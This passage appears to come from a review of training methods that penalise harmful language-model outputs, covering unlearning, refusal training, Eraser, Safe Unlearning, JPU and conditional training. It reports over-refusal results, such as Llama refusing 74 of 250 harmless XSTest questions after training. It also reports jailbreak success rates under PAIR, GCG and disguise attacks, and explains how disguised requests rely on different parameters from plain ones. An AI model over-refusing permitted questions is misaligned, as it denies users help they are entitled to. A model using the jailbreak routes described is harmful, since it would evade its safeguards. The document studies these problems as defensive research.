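Tests on factual knowledge show a much narrower effect. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing dangerous knowledge of biology from Llama 3 8B. It used about 353,000 multiple-choice questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from the removed ones. Accuracy fell most on nearby topics and, for nearly all the methods, recovered on more distant ones. Gradient ascent with a retain set was among the exceptions, with large losses on distant topics as well. Even on the closest topics, accuracy fell much less than on the original test of dangerous knowledge.

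Both studies include RMU and Circuit Breaker (Rinberg and colleagues call the latter Representation Rerouting). In Llama, the two methods kept the success rate of hand-written disguises of unseen harmful requests below 4%, but their effect on biology facts was mostly local. The training data differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that a habit of answering harmful requests spreads widely, while knowledge of one subject is less closely tied to knowledge of another.

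The requests a model represents similarly can also differ from those a person would consider related. *PrivUn* (2026) studied models trained to forget personal information and found that forgetting spread to related records through shared representations, not through explicit links such as who knows whom. A developer may therefore be unable to predict from a request's subject alone which other requests a penalty will affect.

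### Harms that the penalty misses

PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request after each failed attempt, still succeeded on 26 of the 100 unseen requests against Mistral and 15 against Llama. Many of the requests that succeeded were open-ended writing tasks, such as a post arguing that people with disabilities are a burden on the economy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the knowledge behind such requests as dispersed. Two prejudiced articles can use entirely different arguments, whereas two sets of instructions for the same device mostly repeat each other. Their account of shared phrases and steps implies that penalizing one article should have little effect on the next, though their illustration compares only two sampled answers to each of two requests.

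To look for other gaps, they took 15 requests from each of the 16 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, a test based on regulations and company policies. They then attacked the trained Llama model with GCG. Two further kinds of harm often got through:

- **Implicit harms**, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality, where the answer can be biased without containing anything openly harmful. Most failures under discrimination, hate and harm to children were of this kind.
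- **Harms that depend on policy or purpose**, such as building a chemical sprayer, which could be for a garden or for an attack.

Orgad and colleagues did find that hate speech shares parameters with other harms. Their test may have contained more explicit requests, since the failures on AIR-Bench mainly involved subtle ones. Each AIR-Bench category has only 15 requests, so one answer changes a category's rate by almost seven points. The results therefore indicate which harms are difficult, but not how difficult.

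These gaps are a problem for the original proposal because the DeepMind chatbot's failures were mostly offensive replies to innocent questions, with no set of dangerous steps in common. A penalty could make stock phrases from those replies less likely in many conversations, but replies that offend through tone or context are more like the dispersed and implicit harms than the explicit instructions on which Safe Unlearning did best. The evidence that the effect reaches untrained requests is therefore strongest for explicit instructions, which were not the main failure in DeepMind's test.

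### Harmless questions that the model refuses

Over-refusal occurs when the same generalization extends to harmless questions that sound alarming. XSTest contains 250 such questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 74 of them, up from 10, and Mistral refused 18, up from 7, so the size of the problem differed greatly between the two models.

Training Llama on refusal targets did not by itself cause much over-refusal, raising the rate only from 4.0% to 4.4%. With DPO, a smaller β improved protection but raised over-refusal from 8.8% to 35.6%. Strong protection does not always require many false refusals, though, since Circuit Breaker stopped nearly all the hand-written disguises with an over-refusal rate of 5.2%. Its answers to harmful requests were more often nonsense, which doesn't help an attacker but also gives no explanation to a user who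 deserves one.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write 100 harmless questions about subjects that appeared in the penalised answers, such as how cash machines work and the legal uses of a private internet connection. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of these and Mistral to 99%. This is compatible with the XSTest result because GPT-4o's questions were about sensitive subjects in innocent language, while the XSTest questions use alarming language for innocent purposes. Llama kept the information but reacted too strongly to alarming wording.

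A developer can reduce the problem by adding harmless questions that sound alarming, with helpful answers, to the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues recommend this based on earlier work with Circuit Breaker, but did not try it with Safe Unlearning. A developer who tries it should keep some of these questions out of training and use them for testing, because good answers to the trained questions would not show that the model also answers new ones well.

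### Eraser and the question of damage

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, reached a similar result with gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. They used the 520 requests of AdvBench, another standard collection, and an uncensored model again wrote the harmful answers. To prepare the model for disguises, they surrounded each request with random text that changed on every pass through the data. They also trained the model to reproduce two kinds of answers that it had given before the penalty:

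- answers to ordinary questions about things named in the harmful answers, such as the uses of potassium nitrate
- its own refusals of the harmful requests

They switched the penalty off once its loss reached −2 and continued the other training. If that figure is an average per token, as its size suggests, a typical token in a harmful answer still had a probability of about 0.14 when the penalty ended. Safe Unlearning pushed the probability of harmful answers far below that level.

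Lu and colleagues tested requests that were closer to the training data than those in the HarmBench experiment. They took 139 topics from AdvBench and worded each in three new ways, which gave 417 requests. The attack success rate on these fell from 23.7% to 0.5% with a popular hand-written disguise, and from 77.0% to 8.2% with an attack that rewrites requests persuasively. This is good evidence that the effect extends to new wordings and disguises, but not that it extends to new topics.

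For comparison, the same model was trained to refuse disguised requests that had previously worked. The refusal-trained model did about as well as Eraser on the kinds of disguise it had seen but worse on the persuasive rewriting, where 18.0% of the attacks still succeeded. Refusal training can evidently handle disguises that appear in its training data, but the data for the refusal baseline in the HarmBench experiment contained none. The refusal-trained model also refused 49.0% of harmless questions about harmful topics, such as what the legal risks of an act are, while Eraser refused 8.7% and the original model 8.0%.

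The most useful control replaced the harmful answers with random tokens. Gradient ascent on these tokens, without the losses that preserve ability, still cut the success rate of the hand-written disguise on the AdvBench requests from 19.6% to 5.4%. It also lowered average accuracy on seven ability tests from 63.6% to 61.7%. Adding the preserving losses brought accuracy back to 63.6% and the disguise's success rate back up to 19.0%. With real harmful answers and the same preserving losses, the success rate was 0.6%.

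A model can therefore appear safer because the training has damaged its ability to follow any instruction. The control rules this out for Eraser, since only the harmful answers gave protection that lasted after the model recovered its ability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not run such a control. MMLU and MT-Bench scores stayed steady in their tests, so general damage is an unlikely explanation, but the rise in over-refusal suggests that some of Llama's protection comes from excessive caution.

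### SafeLLM and later comparisons

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's own replies, as the DeepMind proposal does. A classifier and the model itself judge each reply. If they find it harmful, the program identifies the token most responsible and the layers that contributed most to that token. It then changes those layers to suppress the token while limiting the effect on harmless text. Because this method edits the parameters directly instead of using a likelihood penalty, it shows only that a repair based on recorded replies can extend to requests the model was not trained on.

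On test requests based on two other collections, disguises succeeded 72% to 90% of the time against three older models, and SafeLLM reduced this rate to between 5.7% and 7.9%. The researchers also tested Eraser, which reduced it to between 7.3% and 8.7%, and Safe Unlearning, which reduced it to between 6.7% and 7.4%. They describe SafeLLM as consistently the best, but Safe Unlearning did better with Llama 2 on one of the collections, at 6.9% against SafeLLM's 7.9%. The gaps are too small to rank the methods, and they are little evidence that using the model's own replies makes the effect spread further.

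A retest by Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, was less favourable. They built a set of 70,000 disguised prompts from six attack methods and tried it on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| Eraser | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 12.2% |

On Llama 3, the two penalties made almost no difference to this mixture, although they helped against other attacks in the same study. Safe Unlearning raised over-refusal there only from 3.2% to 5.4%. Together, the limited spread of protection and the small rise in over-refusal would fit a weaker penalty than the one in the original experiment. The team was comparing rival methods with its own and may have tuned the rivals less carefully, but the disagreement with the original experiment shows that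 100 training examples do not guarantee wide protection.

Wang, Jian and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers of a model trained with Eraser, successful disguised requests relied on largely different parameters from plain harmful requests. The two sets of parameters converged only towards the final layers. This partly supports the idea that a disguise changes the question more than the answer. It also suggests how an attack can get around a penalty that acted mainly on the parameters used by plain requests.

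The JPU method repeatedly searches for disguised harmful requests that still work on the current model and trains the model to refuse them, while also adjusting its internal representations. A version with a fixed collection of disguises did worse, even when the collection was made more varied. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a similar advantage in sampling new answers to penalise during training. After JPU training, 12.2% of the disguised prompts still succeeded against Llama 3.

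## General ability: what is lost and how it is protected

A language model produces insults and useful answers with the same parameters, so a penalty that generalizes to harmful requests outside the training data can also affect ordinary conversation. The damage can range from using a few common words too rarely to answering every prompt with gibberish.

### Words that insults share with ordinary text

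He and Glass saw the milder problem when they penalised hand-written insults. Words that appeared often in the insults sometimes became unlikely in normal text too, especially when the ordinary training had a low weight. For example, "You are stupid" and "how are you" share the words "you" and "are", so penalising the first sentence can make both words less likely in the second.

A short calculation shows how the effect crosses from one text to another. A token's score is the inner product ⟨w, h⟩ of its own vector and the vector for the text so far. If the token's probability is p, a gradient-ascent step of size s changes w by −s(1 − p)h. In a different text, with vector h′, the token's score then changes by

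−s(1 − p)⟨h, h′⟩.

The score falls in any text whose vector points in roughly the same direction as h. Zhang and colleagues use the same gradient, in a simple classifier, to explain why gradient ascent ruins models. If 400 of 500 insults contain "you", one pass through the list lowers the score of "you" 400 times, while the score of a word that occurs once is lowered once. Real training also changes the parameters that produce h, which can spread the damage further.

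To prevent this damage, He and Glass exempted six common words ("you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do") and the end-of-sentence token from the penalty. With this exemption and the ordinary training, perplexity on normal text rose only from 59.5 to 60.4 for the Ubuntu chatbot and from 42.8 to 42.9 for Switchboard. For OpenSubtitles it rose from 70.8 to 77.9, but it fell to 68.8 when they added 500 paraphrased insults, so part of the rise may be noise. For ordinary inputs, each chatbot's ten highest-ranked replies overlapped by more than 90% with those from before the training.

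The end-of-sentence token caused more trouble in their other experiment, which penalised the chatbot's own overused replies. Each reply ended with this token, so every update made the model less likely to stop. It began to write long, ungrammatical replies, one of which ended "a real valid deterrent crime crime yeah i'm satisfied trying not to". Exempting the token completely made replies extremely short, probably because the penalty still lowered the probability of the words that could have continued them. He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal penalty for that token.

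In a file of identified failures, too, nearly all the harmful replies end with the same token, and many will open with the same few polite words, however much they differ otherwise.

### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) tested gradient ascent on much larger models. They recommend it to teams that have collected their model's bad answers through red teaming or user reports but cannot afford to have people write good ones. In their tests, however, the penalised answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions with harmful and safe answers, rather than from the models being trained.

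They began with gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters. After about 1,000 batches the model no longer gave harmful answers, but its answers to ordinary questions had also stopped making sense. When they asked which language all people in Europe speak, it wrote "### Answer:" over and over.

Their remedy was a loss with three parts, each with its own weight:

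- **The penalty** is gradient ascent on the harmful answers. It covers only the tokens of the answer, because including the question made it much less effective.
- **The random-answer loss** is ordinary training on answers to unrelated questions, which they paired at random with the harmful prompts. The answers are irrelevant but grammatical, so the model practises writing proper sentences where the penalty pushes it towards nonsense.
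- **The KL term** keeps the model's predictions on normal questions close to those of the original model.

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives token v a probability of P(v) and the current model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree on every token. Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1. If "Paris" drops to 0.6 and "Lyon" rises to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. If "Paris" rises to 0.99, the divergence is still 0.14, although the ordinary training loss for "Paris" would count that rise as an improvement.

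The KL term therefore protects every token that was plausible under the original model, while ordinary training protects only the one in the recorded answer. P(v) weights each term of the sum, so the divergence becomes large when the probability of a once-common token falls close to zero, as it could for "you" in the insult experiment. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal answers did not preserve ability well and that the KL term worked best.

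The table shows the main results. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the harmful prompts used in training. The last two columns cover answers to normal questions. Reward is another model's estimate of their quality, and similarity is how closely they match the original model's answers. Higher is better for both.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, trained prompts | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Diversity | Reward | Similarity |
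|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| OPT-1.3B, penalty and KL | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| OPT-1.3B, all three losses | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.823 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| OPT-2.7B, penalty and KL | 1.5% | 4% | 0.206 | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| OPT-2.7B, all three losses | 3% | 4% | 0.275 | −2.96 | −1.16 |
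| Llama 2 7B, original | 54% | 51.5% | 0.355 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, penalty and KL | 2% | 1% | 0.953 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
| Llama 2 7B, all three losses | 1% | 3% | 0.240 | −3.44 | −1.32 |

Harmful answers almost vanished in all three models, including on prompts outside the training data, but most of the answers that replaced them were blank or nonsensical. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models had forgotten harmful behaviour in general, though a model that gave blank answers to any question resembling the training prompts would have the same low rates of harmful answers.

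They also credit the random answers with preserving ability, but the evidence is weak. On OPT-1.3B, diversity recovered to 0.832, but this version was also trained with a learning rate ten times lower, which makes each update smaller. On the other two models, diversity stayed low or fell, and the answers to normal questions became less like the original model's.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) repeated this training with worse results, reported in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*. They took harmful and normal questions from the same two collections and trained OPT-2.7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The perplexity of the models' answers to normal questions, measured with GPT-2, rose from between 19 and 32 before training to above 1,000 afterwards for all three models, even with the random answers and the KL term.

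The strength of the training may explain part of the disagreement. For OPT-2.7B, Liu and colleagues list a learning rate 100 times the one Yao and colleagues used. For Llama 2 7B, however, their rate was a tenth of Yao and colleagues', and the answers still deteriorated badly.

The amount of damage also depends on the model. In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined a penalty and a KL term with a loss that pulls the model's outputs towards the average of ordinary, harmless ones. On normal questions, a perplexity-based fluency score (lower is better) barely changed for ChatGLM2, from 1.18 to 1.17, but worsened for OPT-1.3B, from 3.14 to 4.43. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers left OPT-1.3B at 3.13. Each score averages only 50 samples, but the contrast suggests that a protection that works on one model needs retesting on another.

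### Why the retain set must look like the harmful set

A retain set protects the model's ability only on the kinds of text it contains. If the harmful set consists of questions and answers and the retain set consists of passages from novels, the model can satisfy both losses by learning a crude rule, which is to write nonsense after a question and continue normally after prose. The retain loss stays low because the retain set has no examples in question-and-answer format. Yao and colleagues observed shortcuts of this kind when the two formats differed substantially.

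They therefore matched the formats. For harmful answers, they used TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions, as the retain set. When they trained models to stop reproducing a Harry Potter novel, they used BookCorpus, a collection of books.

Matching the format removes the easiest way to tell the two sets apart, but a model may still separate them by subject or tone. Yao and colleagues relied on such a difference in a third experiment. They penalised false answers to deliberately misleading questions and used straightforward questions as the retain set. They describe the model's task as learning which questions to answer. False answers from OPT-1.3B fell from 58.5% to 11%, and the diversity of its answers to the misleading questions fell from 0.852 to 0.015. The model had learned to recognise misleading questions and produce almost nothing in response.

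This shortcut would harm the DeepMind chatbot, because many of its offensive replies followed innocent questions. If the retain set held only encyclopedia questions, the model could learn to give no real answer whenever someone asked about its feelings or opinions. The retain set would need to include similar personal questions with good answers. Llama's over-refusal after Safe Unlearning may have a similar cause, since that method's retain set held only ordinary dialogues.

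Yao and colleagues measured general ability on TruthfulQA, which was also their retain set. This made the test lenient, and a different set of questions would better measure how much ability the model lost.

### Collapse under gradient ascent and NPO

A well-chosen retain set may still fail to protect a model from gradient ascent, because the updates do not shrink as training continues. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, the benchmark used in many of the experiments on invented authors. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on the full set and then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

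The researchers scored models on model utility, which covers general ability and knowledge of the real world, and on forget quality. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one that never trained on the authors to be forgotten. If it is above 0.05, the test finds no significant difference between the two models, and the researchers count that as meaningful forgetting.

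Under gradient ascent alone, utility quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then dropped too, because a model that writes gibberish does not resemble one that never learned about an author. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then declined drastically, with or without a retain set. On the larger tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop.

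Under NPO, forget quality levelled off after several passes through the data and stayed there. Only versions of NPO made the model meaningfully forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain set did so while keeping most of the model's utility. That model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong details, and it still answered other questions correctly. Models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors tended to give that answer to common-sense questions too.

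The retain set also helped with forgetting. Zhang and colleagues kept the weight of the NPO loss at 1 and raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and then declined. They suspect that the retain set preserves sentence patterns, so the penalty acts on the facts. With a weight of 12, a model could forget 90% of the authors and keep a utility score above 0.55.

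These experiments are good evidence that a fading penalty is safer for forgetting facts. Forget quality has no direct equivalent for insults, because nobody has a version of the chatbot that never learned to insult people to use as a comparison.

### Penalising only the words that matter

He and Glass chose by hand which words to exempt from the penalty, and newer methods automate the choice. The reason, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), is that most penalties apply as strongly to punctuation and articles as to the words that carry the unwanted content.

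Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, pick out the important words by the model's uncertainty. At each position they calculate the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

The entropy H is close to zero when one token is almost certain, as with many instances of "the", and larger when several tokens are plausible, as with a name. In a completion of n tokens, the penalty on each token is multiplied by nH divided by the sum of all the entropies, so the average weight is 1. In a TOFU answer stating that an author "predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", the method puts most of the weight on "Love Inspired", the only new information in the sentence.

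When Llama 3.2 1B was trained to forget 10% of the authors, gradient ascent reduced its utility by 4.3%, NPO by 6.6% and the entropy method by 3.5%. All three methods used a retain set, but only NPO and the entropy method passed the test for meaningful forgetting. On Llama 2 7B, the entropy method reduced utility by 1.8% and NPO by 6.3%, but only NPO passed the test. The entropy method's advantage over NPO is therefore clear only in the smaller model.

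The gain was also small for dangerous knowledge. Koh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do worse on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. To compare the methods fairly, they chose settings that lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam, from 45% to about 35%. Guessing gives 25%, so each method removed about half of the model's margin over chance. At these settings, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 53.0% to 36.5% with the entropy method, 37.3% with NPO and 39.8% with gradient ascent.

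Another way to decide which tokens to spare is to let the retain set decide. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, train a small scorer alongside the model. It learns to give a token a high weight if lowering that token's probability does not conflict with the retain loss. For the penalty they build on the loss

p^β log p,

where p is the token's probability and β is a positive number. This loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), which is about 0.14 when β is 0.5. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a built-in place to stop.

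Yüce and colleagues also tested whether choosing the right tokens is enough. On Llama 3.2 1B, they tried different loss functions with labels that mark exactly which tokens in each TOFU answer carry the fact. Their net score is the percentage reduction in what the model reveals about the forgotten authors, minus the percentage drop on the authors it should remember.

| Tokens penalised | Penalty | Net score |
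|---|---|---|
| All | Fading | 41.5 |
| Correct ones, from labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Correct ones, from labels | Fading | 86.2 |
| Chosen by the scorer | Gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Chosen by the scorer | Fading, adjusted to the scorer | 78.1 |

With perfect labels of which tokens to penalize, gradient ascent on those tokens did slightly worse than a fading loss applied to every token. Selecting tokens brought a large gain only when combined with a fading loss. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) uses two helper models to find the tokens specific to the unwanted text and reports that this preserves ability well. In Yüce and colleagues' comparison, a similar method that used gradient ascent as its penalty scored only 27.2.

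Rankings like these can easily change. Yüce and colleagues tuned every method thoroughly and found that several older ones did much better than earlier papers had reported. Among the existing methods, RMU, which changes internal representations, ranked second to JensUn on the larger TOFU model. Yüce and colleagues' final results come from single runs.

None of these token-selection tests used harmful replies. Selection probably works better on facts than on harmful replies, because a fact usually depends on a name, a date or a rare word. "Nobody would miss you" is cruel but contains only common words, so a penalty that spared common words would barely make it less likely.

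### What the ability measures miss

Most of these studies report that general ability survived, and each did so with measures that overlook some kinds of damage.

He and Glass measured perplexity on ordinary text, which averages over many tokens. If the end-of-answer token became ten times less likely where it belongs, the perplexity of a 100-token answer would rise by only 2.3%, but the chatbot would often fail to stop. Perplexity is also computed with the correct preceding words given at every step, so it cannot show how one bad word leads to another when the model writes freely.

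Liu and colleagues avoided the second problem by measuring the perplexity of answers that the models wrote themselves. This measure can detect gibberish, but not whether an answer is relevant, true or safe. After fine-tuning on harmless answers, their Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 15.8 on normal questions, better than the original model's 19.8, but it still gave harmful answers to 52% of the harmful prompts. Repetitive text can also score well, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Yao and colleagues withheld the fluency score when more than 80% of the text was one repeated character.

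Reward scores are hard to interpret when answers have changed a lot. In Yao and colleagues' results, OPT-2.7B's reward on normal questions rose after the penalty, while its answers became less like the original model's. Yao and colleagues attribute one such rise to chance. With all three losses, Llama 2's reward barely moved, but its similarity score dropped from −0.42 to −1.32. A reward model trained to rank ordinary chatbot answers may be unreliable on blank or broken ones.

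The diversity measure counts variety only within each answer, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same well-formed sentence would score highly. Llama 2's score rose from 0.355 to 0.953 under the penalty, but this is weak evidence that its answers to harmful prompts became almost three times as informative.

Multiple-choice exams test whether a model can pick the right option, and a model can keep that skill when it no longer writes well. The clearest case in Yüce and colleagues' tests is JensUn, Singh and colleagues' method of training a model to reply "No idea". After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with JensUn to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, its MMLU score fell only from 66.6 to 65.3. But its free-form answers won just 11% of comparisons with the original model's (50% would mean no difference), and its text became much more repetitive. The damage is not inevitable, since the same method won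 46.5% of comparisons on a second benchmark with a different model. Safe Unlearning without its retain set showed a similar gap between exam scores and conversation.

A broad exam is also a poor measure of damage close to the penalised material. On that second benchmark, NPO made Phi-3 Mini forget ten famous people. The model's score on facts it was supposed to keep fell by 39%, while its MMLU score fell only from 70.1 to 68.1.

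Human judges catch much of what automatic scores miss. He and Glass had raters compare replies from before and after the training against overused replies, using 300 samples for each dataset. On Switchboard, the raters preferred the new reply in 36.4% of cases and the old one in 18.3%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred the new replies on the other two datasets. This is the best evidence in these studies that a model can be penalized for its own outputs and still converse as well as before. However, He and Glass still noticed replies unrelated to the input, and they did not ask people to rate the chatbots trained against insults.

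### When a blank answer counts as safe

A harm classifier checks only whether an answer is harmful, so a model that gave only empty answers would be rated perfectly safe. Liu and colleagues' guidelines for their GPT-4 judge, for example, list blank space, random characters and "Sky is blue, grass is green" as harmless answers to a question about ruining a neighbour's lawn.

Yao and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that a developer without examples of good answers can hope only to stop the bad ones, and that a single harmful answer can lose a user's trust after hundreds of good ones. The argument is reasonable for requests that a chatbot should decline anyway, since a person who wants help with a crime loses nothing of value when the reply is blank.

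Counting blank answers as harmless can make comparisons between methods misleading. Yao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people prefer. That model gave harmful answers to 4% of the trained prompts and 7.5% of the unseen ones. The penalty with the KL term reduced those rates to 1% and 3%, using about 2% of the computing time. Yao and colleagues describe this as better alignment, but the diversity of the answers was only 0.118 under the penalty, compared with 0.868 under reinforcement learning. If blank answers counted as failures, reinforcement learning could well have the lower failure rate.

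Yao and colleagues suggest two ways to make the output readable. Software can detect nonsense and show a fixed message instead, or the training can use a sentence such as "I can't assist it" in place of random answers. The second method kept the harmful rates at 1% and 3% and raised diversity to 0.864. Either method is enough for a request that deserves a refusal.

A harm classifier is not enough to judge replies to the innocent questions in DeepMind's test, because it would pass a blank reply or a needless refusal. A developer who penalises recorded harmful replies to such questions needs to count useful answers separately from harmless ones, on both the recorded questions and ordinary ones.

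## Other ways to train on the same failures

A developer who has recorded a harmful reply does not have to penalise it. The record can also supply a refusal target, half of a preference pair, a text labelled as bad, or a test input for reinforcement learning. Suppose again that a user asked, "Do you like talking to me?", and the chatbot replied, "Not really, you're boring." Each method makes a different training example from this failure:

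| Method | What the model trains on | Effect of the training | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The question and the insult | The insult becomes less likely | Usually a retain set; for NPO, a copy of the original model |
| Refusal target | The question and "I'm happy to keep chatting" | The new answer becomes more likely | A good answer |
| Preference pair | The question, the new answer and the insult | The new answer gains on the insult | A better answer; for DPO, a copy of the original model |
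| Labelled text | The question, a marker for bad text and the insult | The insult becomes more likely after that marker | Labelled good text, and a marker for good text whenever the model is used |
| Negative reward | The question and whatever the model now replies | Replies with bad scores become less likely | A scorer that can judge new replies |

Training toward a refusal doesn't use the insult. The replacement here has to be a real answer, because declining a friendly question would be over-refusal. The model can sometimes write that answer itself. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write inputs on which a second model fails. For safety failures, they had the second model answer those inputs again under a prompt tailored to the task, then fine-tuned it on the new answers. This takes little effort, but in Zhang, Yang and colleagues' tests,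 refusal training without a penalty left more than half of the hand-written disguises working against Llama.

A developer can make a preference pair by sampling the chatbot again until it gives an acceptable reply, then pairing that reply with the recorded harmful one. If the two replies are too similar, training on the pair can make the acceptable one less likely too, an effect called likelihood displacement.

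Unlike the other methods, labelling uses ordinary training on the insult. This makes the insult more likely, but only after a marker that the developer never intends to use.

### Penalties and labels compared

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared the unlikelihood loss with labelling and several other methods. The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The bad text came from existing web text and code, not from the models themselves.

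They ran the comparison on three faults: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the official style guide. A program scored every sentence or line of the training data, and a threshold separated good from bad. They then tried these alternatives to ordinary training:

- **Filtering** drops documents with a low average score.
- **Conditional training** puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before every sentence or line and trains on all of it in the ordinary way. When the model is in use, its text begins with the "good" marker.
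- **Unlikelihood** applies the ordinary loss to good text and the unlikelihood loss to bad text.
- **Weighted regression**, in two versions, is ordinary training that gives better text more weight.

Conditional training worked best overall, cutting the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Unlikelihood also reduced toxicity a great deal, but it barely reduced the amount of personal information in the samples. The two weighted methods improved little on ordinary training and made the model considerably less capable.

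The researchers also red-teamed the models for ten rounds. In each round, another language model wrote new prompts based on those that had already provoked the worst text. Unlikelihood training was far better than every other method at preventing toxicity, but the worst at preventing leaks of personal information. Every model was still getting worse after the tenth round.

Unlikelihood training sometimes reduced the model's general ability, which complicates the case for it. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training slightly beat ordinary training. The unlikelihood model trained against toxicity scored very low, while the one trained against personal information matched ordinary training. On programming problems, unlikelihood consistently came last, and conditional training no longer beat ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues tuned each method separately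 for each fault, so the personal-information model may have had a milder penalty, which would explain why it kept its ability but gave poor protection.

This experiment is the closest to a direct test of the loss that the DeepMind study suggested, and it partly supports the suggestion. The unlikelihood loss can make a model very hard to provoke into toxic language, but in this experiment this came with a serious loss of ability. The models were tiny by current standards, and a large model that already writes well may lose less.

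Markers worked much better on single sentences than on whole documents, so a developer labelling the DeepMind chatbot's reply about not being an idiot should mark only the insulting sentence and leave the friendly opening as good text. Conditional training also worked less well when it started late. When the researchers began it halfway through the data, the score for personal information ended at 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used it from the start, and the gap was wider when they began later still. A developer who labels recorded failures has to start late, because those failures come from a model that already exists.

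### Why a warning can teach what it warns against

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that labelling can backfire. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary code mixed with a small amount of material about security flaws, then asked the resulting models to write everyday functions, such as database queries, that a programmer could write safely or unsafely.

| Material added to the training data | Answers with flawed code |
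|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in news or fiction | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made little difference. Every answer from the model trained on them also included a warning, often followed by the code it warned against.

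A little probability explains how this can happen when Korbak and colleagues' markers worked. Suppose every reply begins with a marker, either "good" or "bad". The total probability of an insult y in answer to an input x is then

p(y | x) = p(bad | x) p(y | x, bad) + p(good | x) p(y | x, good).

Suppose the model opens with the marker "bad" one time in ten and "good" otherwise. It insults the user half the time after "bad" and one time in a thousand after "good". If the model chooses its own marker, it insults about 5% of users. If the developer always supplies "good", it insults 0.1%. Training has tied most of the insults to the "bad" marker, which the developer can avoid, but it has not made insults rare in general.

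In Enkhbayar's test, nobody supplied a marker. The model had learned that answers to this kind of request start with a warning, so it wrote the warning itself and continued as the training data did. In the equation, p(bad | x) had risen to almost 1. A penalty works differently because it puts the judgement "bad" in the loss, where it reverses the direction of the update, rather than in the text, where it is only more text to predict.

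Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model fails to separate describing a flaw from committing it. The evidence comes from a second small model, in which an internal feature was about equally active when the model wrote flawed code with and without a warning, and much less active when it wrote secure code. But the code was flawed in both cases, so one would expect similar activity however the model interpreted the warning.

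The study is also small, with rates that are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 answers for each version. With a sample that size, a warning could have lowered the true rate by 20 percentage points without the test detecting it. Enkhbayar reports that safety instructions in the prompt did not help, but the only starting rate quoted for those tests is 7%, so there was little to reduce. A fairer comparison with conditional training would mark the secure code as well and begin each answer with that marker.

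Even so, the result suggests that a developer who adds recorded insults to the fine-tuning data under the heading "examples of harmful replies" may be teaching the chatbot to insult people. Conditional training carries a related risk even when it works, because anyone who can insert the "bad" marker can still get the model to write toxic text.

### A penalty paired with a refusal

A single update can push the model away from a harmful answer and towards a safe one. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the paper that introduced the collection of harmful requests, trained a model this way. For a harmful input x, a preset harmful text t and a fixed refusal r, they added three losses:

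- an "away" loss, −log(1 − p(t | x))
- a "toward" loss, −log p(r | x)
- the ordinary loss on a retain set of general conversations.

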